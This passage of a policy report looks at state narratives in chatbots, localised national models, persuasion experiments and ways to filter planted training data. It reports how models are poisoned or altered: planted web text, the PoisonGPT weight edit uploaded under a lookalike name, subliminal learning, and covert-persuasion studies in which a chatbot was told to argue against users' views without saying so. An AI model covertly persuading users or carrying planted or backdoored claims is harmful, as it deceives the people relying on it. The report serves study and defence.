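Researchers have no neutral chatbot to compare with, so each group chose its own standard:

| Comparison | What it treats as neutral | What it can miss |
|---|---|---|
| Pan and Xu | An answer with the key facts, as the researchers define them | A slanted answer that includes those facts |
| Liu and colleagues | The same request about another country | Slant in answers the model does give |
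| CAISI | An answer that repeats no Party narrative | Any other government's narratives |
| CEIAS | An answer that mentions China only where relevant | Factual errors and other kinds of slant |
| *Cross-Model Audit* | The average of the tested models | Slant that all of them share |
| *InfoOps Bench* | The model's own response to harmless political requests | Censorship by a model that avoids all politics |
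| Yadav and colleagues | Willingness to discuss a topic | Omission and framing |

DeepSeek V4 Pro's first place therefore means it favours China more than the other eight models do. The ranking doesn't measure how far its answers are from the truth, and adding more Chinese models would change the average. Liu and colleagues' standard is the hardest to dispute, because people who disagree about China can still agree that a model should treat the same petition alike in two cities. Their standard works best for refusals, which are also the easiest kind of censorship for a user to spot.

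### Is exporting a model an influence operation?

China's rules are an organised effort to shape opinion, but their text covers services for people in mainland China, not in other countries. In *Guided Intelligence*, written with funding from Sweden's Psychological Defence Agency, Colville, Yang and colleagues describe a government strategy that encourages AI companies to expand abroad and promotes open-source models. They also discuss the models as a "Trojan horse" for propaganda. The strategy shows that Beijing wants foreigners to use Chinese models, but governments also want foreigners to buy their countries' cars and telephones, so it doesn't show that the purpose is to change foreigners' opinions.

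The answers suggest that the slant mostly isn't designed to persuade foreigners. If Moonshot had designed Kimi for that purpose, the slant should be at least as strong in foreign languages as in Chinese. CAISI found that Kimi K2 Thinking's slant was stronger in Chinese, and CEIAS found the same pattern in three of its four models. The reply about Australia is also poor propaganda because it obviously doesn't answer the question. It looks more like the work of a company that wants to pass a domestic test. DeepSeek V4 Pro's English answers fit this explanation less well, but a company could get the same result by training one model thoroughly for the Chinese market.

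Some Chinese models are therefore vectors for state narratives, but the available evidence doesn't show that exporting them is an influence operation. Leaked instructions in which officials asked a developer to adjust answers for foreign users, for example, would change that assessment. CEIAS reports a finding that comes closer to showing deliberate slant. When researchers at the China Media Project examined Alibaba's Qwen3, it produced rules for questions about China such as "Focus on China's achievements and contributions to the world", while its rules for questions about the United States, Kenya or Belgium were to be neutral and objective. A model's account of its own rules may be partly invented. Even if this one is accurate, it shows favouritism towards China but not which audience Alibaba had in mind.

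Adoption abroad is large but uneven. CAISI found that downloads of DeepSeek's models from model-sharing platforms rose by nearly 1,000% between January and September 2025. It also found that Kimi K2 Thinking had only a tenth as many first-month downloads as DeepSeek-R1. Neither figure measures how many people read the models' political answers. One download can serve many users or none, and many developers want a model for programming, where political topics such as Taiwan seldom come up.

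A government could also quote a chatbot's answer in its publicity and present it as impartial. This would be deceptive if the publicity concealed that the government's own rules had shaped the answer, regardless of how the model came to be used in other countries. To prove the deception, investigators would need the full prompt and the model's version as well as the quotation, because a leading question can produce a convenient answer even from a model that no government has influenced.

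## What risks do national and local-language models carry?

A government that distrusts foreign models can fund its own, but few countries can afford to build every part of one. Many localised models start from a foreign company's weights or are trained on a foreign model's answers, so they may pick up the slant the country wanted to avoid. A model trained entirely within the country can still be influenced from abroad, because a hostile neighbour can publish a large share of the text in a small language.

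### Three ways to build a localised model

| Method | Example | What an adversary could influence | Slant the model could inherit | What the builder can inspect |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Training from the start | TildeOpen (Latvia, 2025) | Web pages in the small language | That of the language's news and official sites | All the training text |
| Further training of an open-weight model | Syaivo (Ukraine, due January 2027), from Google's Gemma 3 | The original training text, or the file the builder downloads | The foreign developer's, from both its data and its post-training | The weights and the added text, but rarely the original text |
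| Learning from a larger model's outputs | CyberAgent's Japanese version of a DeepSeek model (2025) | Anything the larger model learned from | The larger model's positions and omissions | The generated text, and the larger model's weights if they are public |

Tilde, a Latvian language-technology company, trained TildeOpen on 34 European languages. Bergmanis, Kronis and colleagues (2026) report in *TildeOpen LLM* that training took about 1.5 million hours of processor time on a European supercomputer. Before any text was repeated, they had 9.8 billion tokens of Latvian, 77.5 billion of Russian and 397.4 billion of English. To keep the larger languages from dominating, they repeated the Latvian text about 2.35 times and trained on the languages equally at the beginning and in the final quarter of training.

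These steps improve the model's Latvian, but they would also help anyone who plants Latvian text. Supplying 1% of the Latvian tokens would take 98 million tokens, a fortieth of what the same share of the English would take, and the training would repeat the planted pages along with the genuine ones. But 98 million tokens is still about 58,000 documents of the length that Souly and colleagues used for their backdoor. Propastop, an Estonian volunteer group that tracks propaganda, found that the Pravda network's Estonia-facing branch published 1,799 articles in three months (cited in Global Disinformation Index, 2026). Even if every article were in Estonian and 1,000 tokens long, together they would make up only about 0.01% of TildeOpen's Estonian text. But a few of them might be enough to influence the model's answers on a subject that nobody else covers.

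Tilde could search all of this text before training, and it removed some Russian documents on subjects prone to propaganda. By contrast, about half the training data for EuroLLM, another European model trained from scratch, is English, and 9% is split among all the European languages outside the largest Western ones. Its answers in Latvian may therefore depend more on English pages about Latvia.

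Ukraine chose to build its model, Syaivo, by adapting a foreign one, Google's Gemma 3. Its digital ministry and the mobile operator Kyivstar agreed on the project in June 2025. Kyivstar develops and pays for the model, while the ministry coordinates the experts and prepares data, according to Ekonomichna Pravda's *"Сяйво" не зійшло за графіком* (2026). InternetUA's *Від "Дії" до "Мрії"* (2026) reports that about 90 state bodies, universities and media organisations are contributing text. Google trained Gemma 3 partly on the outputs of a larger model, so Syaivo's builders are relying on two earlier stages of training that they can't fully examine.

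Taiwan's government-backed TAIDE, released in 2024, builds on Meta's Llama. Singapore's SEA-LION programme trained its first models from scratch in 2023, but in November 2025 it released a version based on Alibaba's Qwen. A national programme can therefore end up building on a Chinese developer's weights.

CyberAgent's model was built in even more stages. DeepSeek trained a Qwen model on answers from its own larger model, R1, and the Japanese company CyberAgent then trained the result further in Japanese. Training a smaller "student" model on the outputs of a larger "teacher" model is called *distillation*.

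Generated text can also carry claims that someone planted on the web. Graf and colleagues tested the effect of having a model rewrite web pages before developers train on them. Rewriting removed the planted text meant to make models produce gibberish, but about two-thirds of the planted claims remained. A rewritten claim may also read better than the original, which makes it harder to spot.

### How much slant survives further training

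A builder who adapts a foreign model can often choose between a *base* version, which has only been pretrained, and a *chat* version, which has also had post-training. *It's the Humans, Not the Data* (2026) compared the two for models from seven developers, using scenarios that forced a choice between two countries. Alibaba's Qwen 2.5 was neutral about China as a base model, but its chat version strongly favoured China, with an 18-fold shift in the odds. France's Mistral favoured France only when asked in French.

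*Detecting Hidden Behaviors in LLMs via Activation-matched Finetuning* (2026) supports the result for Qwen 2.5 with a different method. It adjusted the base model until its internal activity matched the chat version's on harmless prompts. The two models' activity then also matched on other subjects, but differed on sensitive Chinese politics. The same procedure with Llama 2 produced no such gap for China. Builders who start from a base model and do their own post-training can therefore probably avoid much of the original developer's slant.

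They may not avoid all of the slant. Waight and colleagues changed a model's answers by adding state media to its pretraining data, which is evidence against the claim that slant comes only from post-training. A test that makes a model choose between two countries measures favouritism, so it could overlook false or missing information. For example, a base model trained on censored text might favour no country but still contain little information about Liu Xiaobo.

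Developers who start from the chat version of a model have to change behaviour it already has. The American search company Perplexity did this with DeepSeek-R1 and published the result in February 2025 as R1-1776. *R1dacted* (2025) describes how Perplexity identified about 300 censored topics and retrained the model on 40,000 prompts in several languages. R1-1776 answered questions that R1 had refused and performed about as well as R1 at reasoning.

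The repair was fragile in at least one version. Rager and colleagues, in *Discovering Forbidden Topics in Language Models* (2025), found that a 70-billion-parameter R1-1776 resisted their attempts to bring back the censorship, but a compressed copy refused questions in a pattern that matched the Communist Party's positions. Public bodies with little hardware often run compressed models, so they need to test the exact copy they will use.

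Censorship can also be reduced without retraining. Other groups have removed or edited the parameters most closely linked to R1's censorship, and *Six misconceptions about large language models* (2026) reports that their models answered sensitive questions while keeping most of their performance on standard tests. *Refusal Steering* (2025) reduced political refusals in Alibaba's Qwen3-Next by altering the model's internal activity as it answered. This did not change the model's knowledge or political leanings, so it might now answer a question it used to refuse by giving the official line, which is harder for a user to notice than a refusal.

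Testing a model in one language can miss censorship that appears in another, so a Taiwanese company that tested only in English could approve a model that censors its answers in Chinese. In *Detection Is Cheap, Routing Is Learned*, six of eight models that answered factually in English refused or steered the conversation when asked the same questions in Chinese. One of them, GLM-Z1, answered all 32 questions accurately in English, but in Chinese it refused those about Tiananmen, Hong Kong and censorship.

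Many builders add recipes, exam questions and customer-service conversations in their own language to a model's training without trying to change its politics. The model's political slant would probably remain, since Tian and Rizoiu found that training on unrelated text did nothing to correct errors about capital cities.

When a model's weights are public, a builder can look for slant inside the model. *Cross-Architecture Model Diffing with Crosscoders* (2026) compared the internal activity of different models and found a pattern in both DeepSeek-R1 and Qwen3 that corresponds to alignment with the Chinese government. A builder could check whether this pattern weakens after local training. But the method needs specialists, and a ministry could learn much of the same information by asking the model 100 well-chosen questions in every language its citizens speak.

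### Traits hidden in generated data

R1's censorship passed to models that learned from its outputs, which is unsurprising if those outputs included censored answers. More surprisingly, Cloud, Le and colleagues reported in *Nature* in April 2026 that a model can pass on a trait through text unrelated to that trait, which they called *subliminal learning*.

*Reproducing and Evaluating the Generalizability of Subliminal Learning in Open-Weight Models* (2026) describes a test for subliminal learning. The researchers tell a teacher model that it loves owls, then have it continue number sequences or chess games. They filter out anything that hints at owls and train a student, a fresh copy of the original model, on what is left. When subliminal learning occurs, the student also comes to prefer owls. To check whether the training alone would have had that effect, they train a second student on the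 same kind of text from a model without the instruction. The paper also tests fondness for particular politicians.

Researchers disagree about when this happens. *Subliminal Learning Is Steering Vector Distillation* (2026) found it only with low-rank training, which adjusts far fewer numbers than full fine-tuning, and mainly when teacher and student began as the same model. *Tracing Subliminal Learning Through Pretraining* (2026) found that the two could differ in starting weights, training text, size and design. Part of the disagreement may come from the set-up, because in one of the later paper's two experiments the student learned from the teacher's probabilities for every possible next token, which contain much more information than written text.

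The riskiest combination for a local builder is probably using a Qwen chat model to write training examples for another Qwen model, then training that model by the cheap method. Small teams have good reasons to do this. *Defence against the dark arts of distillation* (2026) warns that a politically biased model could pass on its bias through code or mathematics, and that filtering the content wouldn't help. The example is hypothetical, and a government's position on Taiwan may not transfer as easily as a preference for owls because it is more complicated. But a builder can reduce the risk at little cost by choosing a teacher from a different model family than the student's and testing the student's politics even when the training text has no political content.

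### Altered models under a trusted name

An adversary could also alter a finished model and wait for others to download it. In July 2023 the French start-up Mithril Security demonstrated this with a model it called PoisonGPT. It edited the weights of GPT-J-6B, an open model from the research group EleutherAI, to change a single fact. The altered model named Yuri Gagarin as the first man on the moon but answered other questions normally. Mithril uploaded it to Hugging Face, the main website for sharing models, under the name "EleuterAI", which is missing an "h". On a standard test, the altered model's score differed from the original's by only 0.1 percentage points.

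No state appears to have been caught doing this, though it's possible that nobody has looked very hard. None of the campaigns that VIGINUM, OpenAI and DFRLab exposed is known to have involved an altered model, and the Gagarin example was a harmless demonstration by a company that sells security products.

A modern version might not need a misspelled name. Volunteers publish large numbers of compressed, translated and "uncensored" copies of popular models, and Perplexity's R1-1776 showed demand for political alterations. Perplexity announced what it had changed, but another publisher could advertise a model as free of Chinese censorship and quietly add positions of its own. Builders can check that a downloaded file matches the one the publisher posted, but this doesn't tell them what the publisher changed.

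### Audits in exposed countries

Most audits in countries exposed to Russian or Chinese propaganda have tested foreign chatbots. The largest took place around Latvia's parliamentary election of October 2026, when Bergmanis-Korāts, Tampere and Fillies collected 18,263 answers from four American assistants for a NATO-accredited research centre in Riga (*LLM grooming, measured*, 2026). Sources owned or influenced by a hostile state appeared in 34.6% of answers in Russian, 9.8% in English and 4.0% in Latvian.

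Classifying a source as "influenced" requires judgement. The most cited source was bb.lv, a Russian-language site in Latvia that the researchers consider to follow Kremlin narratives. Propastop's *AI as a conduit for Russian propaganda* (2026) reports that the Russian-language figure fell to 17.8% when the researchers counted only state-owned sources, still more than 12 times the Latvian figure. The Pravda network supplied 1% of the hostile citations, far less than openly Russian institutions such as the foreign ministry. Answers to factual questions were mostly accurate, but only 5.4% of the answers citing the most-used hostile state media identified them as such.

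Google's Gemini cited hostile sources in 57.5% of its Russian answers, while Google's AI Overviews did so in 20%. Both products come from the same company, so how a product searches for and selects pages probably matters more than the country it comes from. A Latvian model connected to a poor search system could do just as badly. Re:Baltica's *Experiment* (2025) had found Gemini the cleanest of five chatbots, but it used only four questions.

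A parallel study in Sweden found hostile sources in 20.9% of answers in Russian and under 1% of those in Swedish, Arabic and Somali. The problem therefore seems to lie with Russian-language sources, not minority languages in general.

Ars Technica's *These LLMs are the best at resisting Russian propaganda* (2026) describes a test by the government-sponsored Institute of the Estonian Language, which put 75 questions to 60 models in Estonian, English and Russian, without web search. The questions covered 14 Russian narratives, including claims about Crimea and the Soviet annexation of the Baltic states. Claude models scored highest, but a Claude model also graded the answers. Propastop's experts checked the grading, though that may not rule out some bias towards Claude models.

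Alibaba's Qwen 3.6 Plus finished near the top in a test of resistance to Russian propaganda, while France's Mistral models were in the bottom third, according to The Decoder's *How easily can Russian propaganda fool AI models?*. Both results are useful to a government choosing a base model. Being European evidently didn't protect Mistral from Russian narratives, and Qwen's good score doesn't show that it is neutral, because the test included no Chinese narratives.

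*Bilingual Bias in Large Language Models* tested 17 models on Taiwan's sovereignty in Chinese and English, and all six from Chinese developers failed. Qwen3 Max and DeepSeek-R1 scored zero out of ten in both languages, while DeepSeek's earlier chat model scored five in Chinese. The paper cites this difference between the DeepSeek models as evidence that reasoning models are more thoroughly censored, but one pair of models and ten questions are weak evidence for such a general claim.

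In Ukraine, the news site Texty.org.ua and the research group OpenBabylon asked 27 open-weight models questions about the country. The most pro-Russian model repeated disinformation in nearly a third of its answers, according to Scroll.media's *27 AI Models Tested on Ukraine*. The questions were in English, so the results are weak evidence of how the models would answer Ukrainians in their own language.

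Policy Genome, another research group, asked six chatbots seven questions about the war in Ukraine, and included Alice, a Russian national product made by Yandex. Alice refused to answer in English, Euronews (2026) reports. In Russian, it said that Ukraine had started the war and that the Bucha massacre was staged, according to the group's founder, Ihor Samokhodskyi. Seven questions are too few to estimate reliably how often Alice makes such claims, but these answers leave little doubt that it follows the Russian government's account.

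The evidence for Moldova is mostly indirect. Maitland, Lee and Roache (2025) found that false claims by Storm-1516 drew 17.7 million views on X before the September 2025 election in Moldova, a country of 2.4 million people. During an earlier election, the Alliance for Securing Democracy ran daily searches on Google and Yandex. Two branches of the US-funded Radio Free Europe/Radio Liberty were the most common sites in the Romanian results, but US-funded outlets were less prominent in the Russian results. A chatbot that searched the same way would give Moldova's two main language groups different sources, and the Romanian speakers' sources would depend partly on American funding.

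### Bans, purchasing tests and national programmes

In 2025 Taiwan, Australia and the Czech Republic barred DeepSeek from official devices or systems, mainly to protect officials' data. Such a ban is easy to understand and enforce, and it stops civil servants from sending documents to a company under Chinese jurisdiction. But it is a poor defence against propaganda, because it doesn't affect what the public uses. Depending on its wording, it may also not cover a local product built on a Chinese model's weights.

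Ukraine judges models by where they run instead of where they come from. Roman Kyslyi, the digital ministry's chief AI officer, calls a model "essentially a commodity" in Marchandon and Lo Nostro (2026), *Ukraine to pick AI models operated without provider control, official says*. He wants models that Ukraine can run on its own servers, where no supplier can switch them off. The US government reinforced that policy when it ordered Anthropic to cut off access to its strongest models. Running a model locally also protects data, but it doesn't change the opinions in the model's output.

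A purchasing office can test those opinions directly. The Estonian results support doing so, since a rule based on nationality would have favoured Mistral over Qwen in a test of Russian narratives. The Institute of the Estonian Language publishes the scores from its *Keelemudelite mõõdupuu* as open data, so a purchasing office could use them for free. But developers can train their models to pass a known set of questions, and a test only covers the narratives its writers thought of.

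Governments can also misuse a purchasing test to impose their own views. China's security standard tests models' political answers, though it covers public services as well as government purchases. The US order that federal agencies buy only "ideologically neutral" models leaves officials to decide what counts as neutral. Questions about checkable facts, such as whether a referendum took place, leave less room for such misuse than questions about values.

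National programmes offer the most control but cost the most. They can use archives that foreign companies have never seen and serve languages that those companies neglect. TildeOpen made up to ten times fewer language errors than Gemma 2 in some smaller languages. The work can be slow, however. Syaivo's planned launch has moved from December 2025 to January 2027, when Gemma 3 will be almost two years old. In the meantime, the assistant in Ukraine's government app runs on Google's Gemini.

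A new model may also change less than its sponsors hope. *Clash of Languages* (Amayuelas, Siatras and colleagues, 2026) compared 11 models from five countries in 16 languages. On subjects such as immigration and climate change, the language of the prompt explained about five times as much of the variation in slant as the choice of model did. This might not hold for territorial disputes, but the result suggests that national models will share many of the leanings of foreign models trained on the same text.

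A state that pays for a model can also control its output, as any Russian government could with Alice. Syaivo has a committee of more than 70 experts to assess its language, history, ethics and technology. How well the committee works as a safeguard depends on whether its members can publish criticism that the ministry dislikes.

Ukraine plans to release Syaivo's datasets as well as the model. The datasets may be more useful than the model, because many Ukrainians will keep using ChatGPT and Gemini, and foreign developers could train on the datasets too.

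## Do answers shaped by propaganda change what people believe?

No published study has measured a change in opinion caused by an influence operation through a chatbot. For a planted claim to have that effect, someone has to ask about the subject, the model has to repeat the claim, the person has to believe it, and the belief has to last or affect what the person does. Audits cover the second step, and persuasion experiments cover the last two, though mostly in conditions unlike everyday use. Together they suggest that the effect on public opinion has so far been small, mainly because few people ask the questions that produce false answers.

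### Who asks, and who checks

About 10% of people use a chatbot for news each week, up from 7% a year earlier, and 1% call it their main source, according to the Reuters Institute's *Emerging uses of AI chatbots for news* (2026). The University of Oxford says the figures come from an online survey of almost 100,000 people in 48 markets. Use is higher among the youngest adults (17%) than the oldest (5%). The trade publication Press Gazette reports that use isn't rising in Britain or the United States.

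Few conversations with chatbots concern politics, and fewer still concern any one political subject. Anthropic analysed 250,000 US conversations with Claude from the last week of September 2026, about five weeks before the midterm elections, and found that 5.75% touched on politics or social issues and 0.51% on elections or voting (cited in Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla, 2026, *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views*).

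The Reuters Institute found that 44% of people who get news from chatbots trust that news, compared with 17% of people who don't use chatbots for news. A third of users had asked a chatbot whether a news source was reliable, and this use ranked high in places with little press freedom, such as Hong Kong and Turkey. A chatbot that calls a state-run front site reliable could therefore mislead people who are trying to check their sources.

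Among survey respondents who use chatbots for news, 42% said they always or often click through to the original source, according to GIJN, a network of investigative journalists. The share of all respondents was only 4%, but that includes everyone who never uses a chatbot for news. People tend to overstate such habits in surveys, so the true share among users is probably lower. Chatbot users were also more likely than users of search engines or social media to say they click to verify a story, and some of them would presumably notice if the source were a Pravda site.

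### What a persuasive conversation can do

Chatbots instructed to persuade people can often shift their views. In *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues, 2025), 76,977 British adults discussed one of 707 political issues with one of 19 models. They rated their agreement with a statement from 0 to 100 before and after the conversation. In the average condition, they moved 9.4 points towards the model's side. The researchers estimate that the most persuasive combination of model, training and instructions would move people by 15.9 points, or 26.5 among those who disagreed at first.

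A month later, 36% to 42% of the effect of conversations with GPT-4o remained. The model was 41% more persuasive in conversation than through a 200-word message it had written, which implies that the message moved people by about seven points. A single chatbot answer is closer to that message than to a nine-minute conversation, although the message was written to persuade.

Tailoring the arguments to the person added less than half a point on average. The number of checkable claims mattered far more, and each extra claim was associated with a gain of about 0.3 points. Many of these claims were false. When the researchers told a March 2025 version of GPT-4o to concentrate on information, its share of accurate claims fell from 78% to 62%, while its persuasiveness rose.

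The falsehoods themselves may not have persuaded people. The researchers also told one model, Llama 3.1 405B, to use made-up information, and it became no more persuasive. But this instruction raised its share of inaccurate claims by only 2.5 percentage points, so the test is weak evidence about how well outright fabrication works. The safest interpretation is that people respond to the number of apparent facts and often can't tell which are wrong. A propagandist could benefit from that even if false claims are no more persuasive than true ones.

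Persuasion can also affect what people do. In *Artificial intelligence can persuade people to take political actions*, Hackenburg, Hewitt and colleagues (2026) had 14,779 British adults talk with models. In some conversations, the model urged them to sign a real petition. These conversations raised the share who signed by 12.8 percentage points in one study and 19.7 in the other. Signing a petition takes little effort, though, and people were paid to take part in the studies.

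The conditions that changed opinions most weren't the ones that produced the most signatures, although with only 15 conditions in one study and eight in the other, a moderate relationship between the two effects could have gone undetected. Still, signing increased mainly among people who already supported the cause, while opinions changed mainly among people who didn't. A state that wanted a protest or a boycott might therefore gain more by mobilising sympathisers than by winning new supporters. But it would need a chatbot that urged people to act, rather than one that only repeated a false claim.

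### A claim mentioned in passing

Velez and colleagues tested persuasion in conditions much closer to ordinary use. They built a chatbot service, recruited registered voters from three US states, and gave them four weeks to get used to it. They then randomly assigned 3,160 people to one of three groups for eight weeks. In the first group, the chatbot argued against the user's view of universal basic income, a regular government payment to everyone, whenever the subject came up naturally. The other two groups used an unmodified chatbot, and one of them had a single, openly persuasive conversation about basic income at the end.

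Eight weeks of hidden persuasion moved opinions by 0.034 standard deviations (a measure of how widely people's answers vary), while the single open conversation moved them by 0.36. On a question resembling a ballot measure, the hidden persuasion had an effect of about 1 percentage point, which was too small to distinguish from zero, and the open conversation had an effect of about 21 points.

Part of the reason is that the subject seldom came up. The chatbot mentioned basic income in about 3.4% of conversations, and 40% of the people it was supposed to persuade never saw it mentioned, even after the researchers added economic news and suggested topics to create openings. But rarity doesn't explain everything. Among people who received the argument because of the hidden instruction, the estimated effect was still only 0.068, and those likely to see the argument more often were no more persuaded.

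Timing may explain some of the remaining gap, because the researchers measured the open conversation's effect immediately and the hidden one's after days or weeks. If the open conversation's effect faded as quickly as in the 2025 experiments, about 0.14 would remain after a month. That is twice the estimate for hidden persuasion, although the hidden estimate is imprecise. Length probably matters too, since the hidden version had a median of 54 words about basic income and the open one had 212. Unlike a chatbot that just repeats a false claim it picked up from a web page, one told to persuade also answers objections and keeps returning to the subject.

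A smaller experiment in the same study more closely resembles someone asking about a contested subject. The researchers paid participants to discuss social media with the chatbot, which gave half of them a favourable view and the rest a balanced one. The favourable version moved opinions by 0.168 standard deviations, of which 0.101 remained three weeks later. A slanted answer had about half the effect of the open conversation when the user had raised the subject, though the two tests used different subjects.

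None of this measures whether people believe a plain factual claim. People can weigh a policy like basic income for themselves, but a student who asks whether Brenik voted to join Karsia probably has no opinion and wants to be told. She may well accept a false "yes". But believing that a referendum took place in 1994 might barely change her view of who should govern the town, so many people could believe the false claim while their political opinions change little.

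Velez and colleagues also found that users noticed the hidden persuasion. They rated the chatbot as slightly more biased and were slightly less willing to keep using it. The researchers see this as a commercial deterrent for AI companies, but it wouldn't deter a foreign contractor, who loses nothing when a company's customers leave.

The researchers acknowledge that persuasion through biased sources might work better than their instruction did. Their service could test this by adding pages from a known influence operation to the search results of half the participants and telling everyone the truth afterwards.

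### Chatbots also correct false beliefs

The same persuasive ability can also reduce false beliefs. Across nine trials, conversations with AI lowered belief in conspiracy theories by an average of 0.45 standard deviations, according to a review that Velez and colleagues cite. *Dialogues with AI Reduce Beliefs in Misinformation but Build No Lasting Discernment* (2025) describes the best-known experiment, in which Costello and colleagues asked participants why they believed a conspiracy theory and the chatbot answered those reasons with evidence. As the paper's title indicates, such conversations don't leave people better at spotting later falsehoods on their own.

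In those trials, too, researchers had told the chatbot to persuade, so an ordinary correction may do much less. *Chatbot Engagement Does Not Always Beget Metalearning* (2026) tested a chatbot in three countries and found that it improved people's ability to tell true claims from false ones by only about 0.1 standard deviations. It also made them slightly less willing to share false claims, but static text and a set of links reduced that willingness about as much.

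In most audits, chatbots debunk false claims more often than they repeat them, so they probably leave users better informed on balance about well-covered subjects. In a data void, where there are few reliable sources, they could leave users worse informed.

### How investigators grade a campaign

Investigators can't directly observe whether a campaign changes people's beliefs, so they usually grade it by how far its material spreads. OpenAI uses the Breakout Scale, which Ben Nimmo devised in 2020. Brookings' *The Breakout Scale* defines its six categories. The examples below are OpenAI's own 2026 gradings.

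| Category | What the material has reached | Campaigns OpenAI placed there |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | One community on one platform | Chinese posts about data centres and tariffs |
| 2 | Several platforms or several communities, but not both | |
| 3 | Several communities on several platforms | International Burke Institute (lower end); Rybar, a Russian network (top end) |
| 4 | Mainstream media | Two campaigns aimed at Argentina and at Africa (both low end) |
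| 5 | Celebrities, politicians or other prominent people who repeat it | The Russian campaign behind the Social Research Center |
| 6 | A policy response or other concrete action, or a call for violence | |

Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI Bans Russian and Iranian ChatGPT Accounts Behind "False Front" Influence Operations* (2026) reports that the Social Research Center's campaign was the first in Category Five that OpenAI had disrupted. The operators had good reason to exaggerate their successes in updates to their bosses, so those claims need outside confirmation.

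A higher category doesn't necessarily mean a larger audience. OpenAI's *Disrupting malicious uses of our models* (2026) describes the campaign in Argentina, which defended an alleged cult leader from Russia who had been arrested there. The campaign's Facebook pages typically had a few hundred followers, but it reached Category Four because regional news sites published some of its articles. Rybar stayed in Category Three, although its main Telegram channel had about 1.4 million subscribers.

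One case in the same report shows how much a post's reach depends on who posts it. A Rybar operator used ChatGPT to write seven posts from a single prompt, and six appeared on X under different accounts. The most viewed got over 150,000 views on an account with more than 600,000 followers, while the least viewed got 57 on an account with 827 followers.

The scale has no category for repetition by a chatbot. If the Pravda network's sites had almost no readers, they could get a low grade even while chatbots repeated their claims in private answers. *Towards A New Toolkit for Measuring AI-Enabled Influence Operations* proposes a framework that also counts individual conversations with AI and information already present in models. This would fill the gap, but outsiders would need AI companies' data to apply the framework, and it would still measure exposure rather than changes in belief.

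Jessica Brandt argues, for the Council on Foreign Relations, that chatbots gave the false Talarico video "the authority of an answer rather than a post" and helped it reach a far broader audience than social media could. The claim about authority is plausible, given how many users trust chatbots. The claim about reach isn't established, because nobody outside the AI companies knows how many people asked a chatbot about the video.

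### A worked estimate

A rough calculation shows what would have to be true for a planted claim to persuade many people. Suppose that the student's country has 10 million adults, of whom 10%, or one million, use chatbots for news. Over some period, the number persuaded that Brenik voted to join Karsia is:

people persuaded = people who ask × share of answers that state the claim as fact × share of those people who are persuaded

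| | Low | Middle | High |
|---|---|---|---|
| People who ask | 100 | 2,000 | 50,000 |
| Answers that state the claim as fact | 5% | 20% | 34% |
| People persuaded by such an answer | 1% | 10% | 21% |
| **Total persuaded** | **0** | **40** | **about 3,600** |

The high figure for people who ask assumes that Brenik attracts as much interest as the US midterms did among Claude's users. If the million users have ten conversations each and 0.5% of those concern Brenik, there would be 50,000 conversations, and the estimate counts each as coming from a different person. The low and middle figures are guesses for an obscure town. The shares of false answers come from audits, and the higher two apply only to subjects with little reliable coverage. The low and high shares persuaded, 1 and 21 percentage points, come from the basic-income experiment, and the middle value is based on the social media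 test. All three are stand-ins because nobody has measured the share for a claim like this one.

Of the three unknowns, the number of people who ask affects the total most. Raising it from its low to its high value, with the other two at their middle values, increases the total from 2 to 1,000. Raising the share of false answers in the same way increases the total only from 10 to 68, and raising the share of people persuaded increases it only from 4 to 84. Even if everyone who received a false answer believed it, the middle total would be 400.

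The formula wrongly treats the three quantities as independent. Obscure subjects produce more false answers but fewer questions, while famous subjects usually do the reverse. Breaking news is an exception because it can produce many of both. A false accusation shortly before an election could therefore come much closer to the high estimate than a story about a border town, and in a close race a few thousand votes can matter. AI companies could replace the weakest number in the calculation by publishing how many people asked about a subject after investigators exposed a campaign.

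## How can developers keep planted material out of training data and find it afterwards?

Developers have the best chance of removing planted material before training, while it is still text that software can search. But no filter can determine whether a claim is true, such as the claim that Brenik voted to join Karsia. Filters check where a page came from, whether it repeats other pages and how well it is written, so an original, well-written article on an unknown site may pass them all. After training, developers can test for particular claims and correct them, but they can't prove that a model contains no planted material.

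### Checking sources

The cheapest defence is to search a crawl for web addresses that investigators have linked to influence operations. Common Crawl has a public index for such searches, and DFRLab used it with a database of Pravda articles. Brandizzi needed 1,482 processor hours, or about a day on one 64-core server, to check 29.1 billion documents against 306 addresses. Training TildeOpen took roughly a thousand times as many hours on much more expensive processors, so even a small developer can afford such an audit.

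Compiling the list is harder. Brandizzi's search probably caught the unrelated Ukrainian and Slovak newspapers called Pravda, so a developer who deleted every match could lose a lot of Ukrainian journalism. Lists also go out of date whenever an operator registers a new address. The 1,183 addresses of official outlets that Li and colleagues compiled are a good start, but they include the BBC and Voice of America, so a developer still has to choose which to exclude.

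Blocking every known government and news site would still miss most copied text. Only 12% of the Chinese pages that Waight and colleagues matched to official wording came from such sites, so about 2.7 million of the 3.1 million pages would remain. To find the rest, developers have to search for the official wording, as Waight and colleagues did, though this misses translations. Deleting only the copied passages would keep the original writing around them.

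### Comments and snapshots

When a Karsian contractor posts comments on other people's websites, developers have no suspicious web address to block. Graf and colleagues suggest that the software that extracts text from web pages could drop comments or filter them separately. Dropping them would remove little text, since only 3.4% of the pages they sampled had comments, but most of what was lost would be informal discussion. They also suggest giving less weight to pages where anyone can post without an account. Neither measure would affect what a state news agency publishes on its own site.

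Developers could also compare snapshots of the same page over time. If a travel blog's page about Brenik had no comments in March but by June had 20 about a referendum, they could set the June version aside. The comparison might also catch a false Wikipedia edit that editors soon reversed. But it would flag every blog whose readers comment regularly, and it can't help with a page that Common Crawl first captured after the comments appeared. Developers who keep only the latest version of each page, as Meta did for Llama 3, would have to compare versions before discarding the older ones.

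Graf and colleagues haven't tested any of these ideas. Website owners could also help, such as by requiring accounts or limiting how fast people can post. WordPress appears on 85.2% of the pages with comments, so stricter default settings there could have a large effect. Automated advertising seems to need no such precautions. The researchers found no text adverts in more than a million advert slots in Common Crawl, because adverts load only when a browser runs the page's code.

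### Duplicates and quality scores

Removing duplicates limits how often a model sees the same text. For most of TildeOpen's languages, Bergmanis and colleagues used software that marks a paragraph as a duplicate when more than half of its five-word sequences have appeared before. The software then drops any document that consists mostly of such paragraphs. This works well against an article that 30 newspapers have reprinted, although one copy remains. It does little against translations or pages that mix official phrases with original writing. In Graf and colleagues' simulation, removing duplicate documents did not change how many planted comments survived.

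Removing duplicates takes more computing resources as the amount of text grows. TildeOpen's English collection was too large for the deduplication software, so the developers relied on whatever duplicate removal the original compilers had done.

Quality filters mostly judge style. Graf and colleagues planted a comment claiming that gravity does not exist in Australia, and the page containing it scored almost 300 times the minimum for its subject. The filters did reject most pages with planted comments:

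- 28.8% passed simple rules on matters such as length and repetition.
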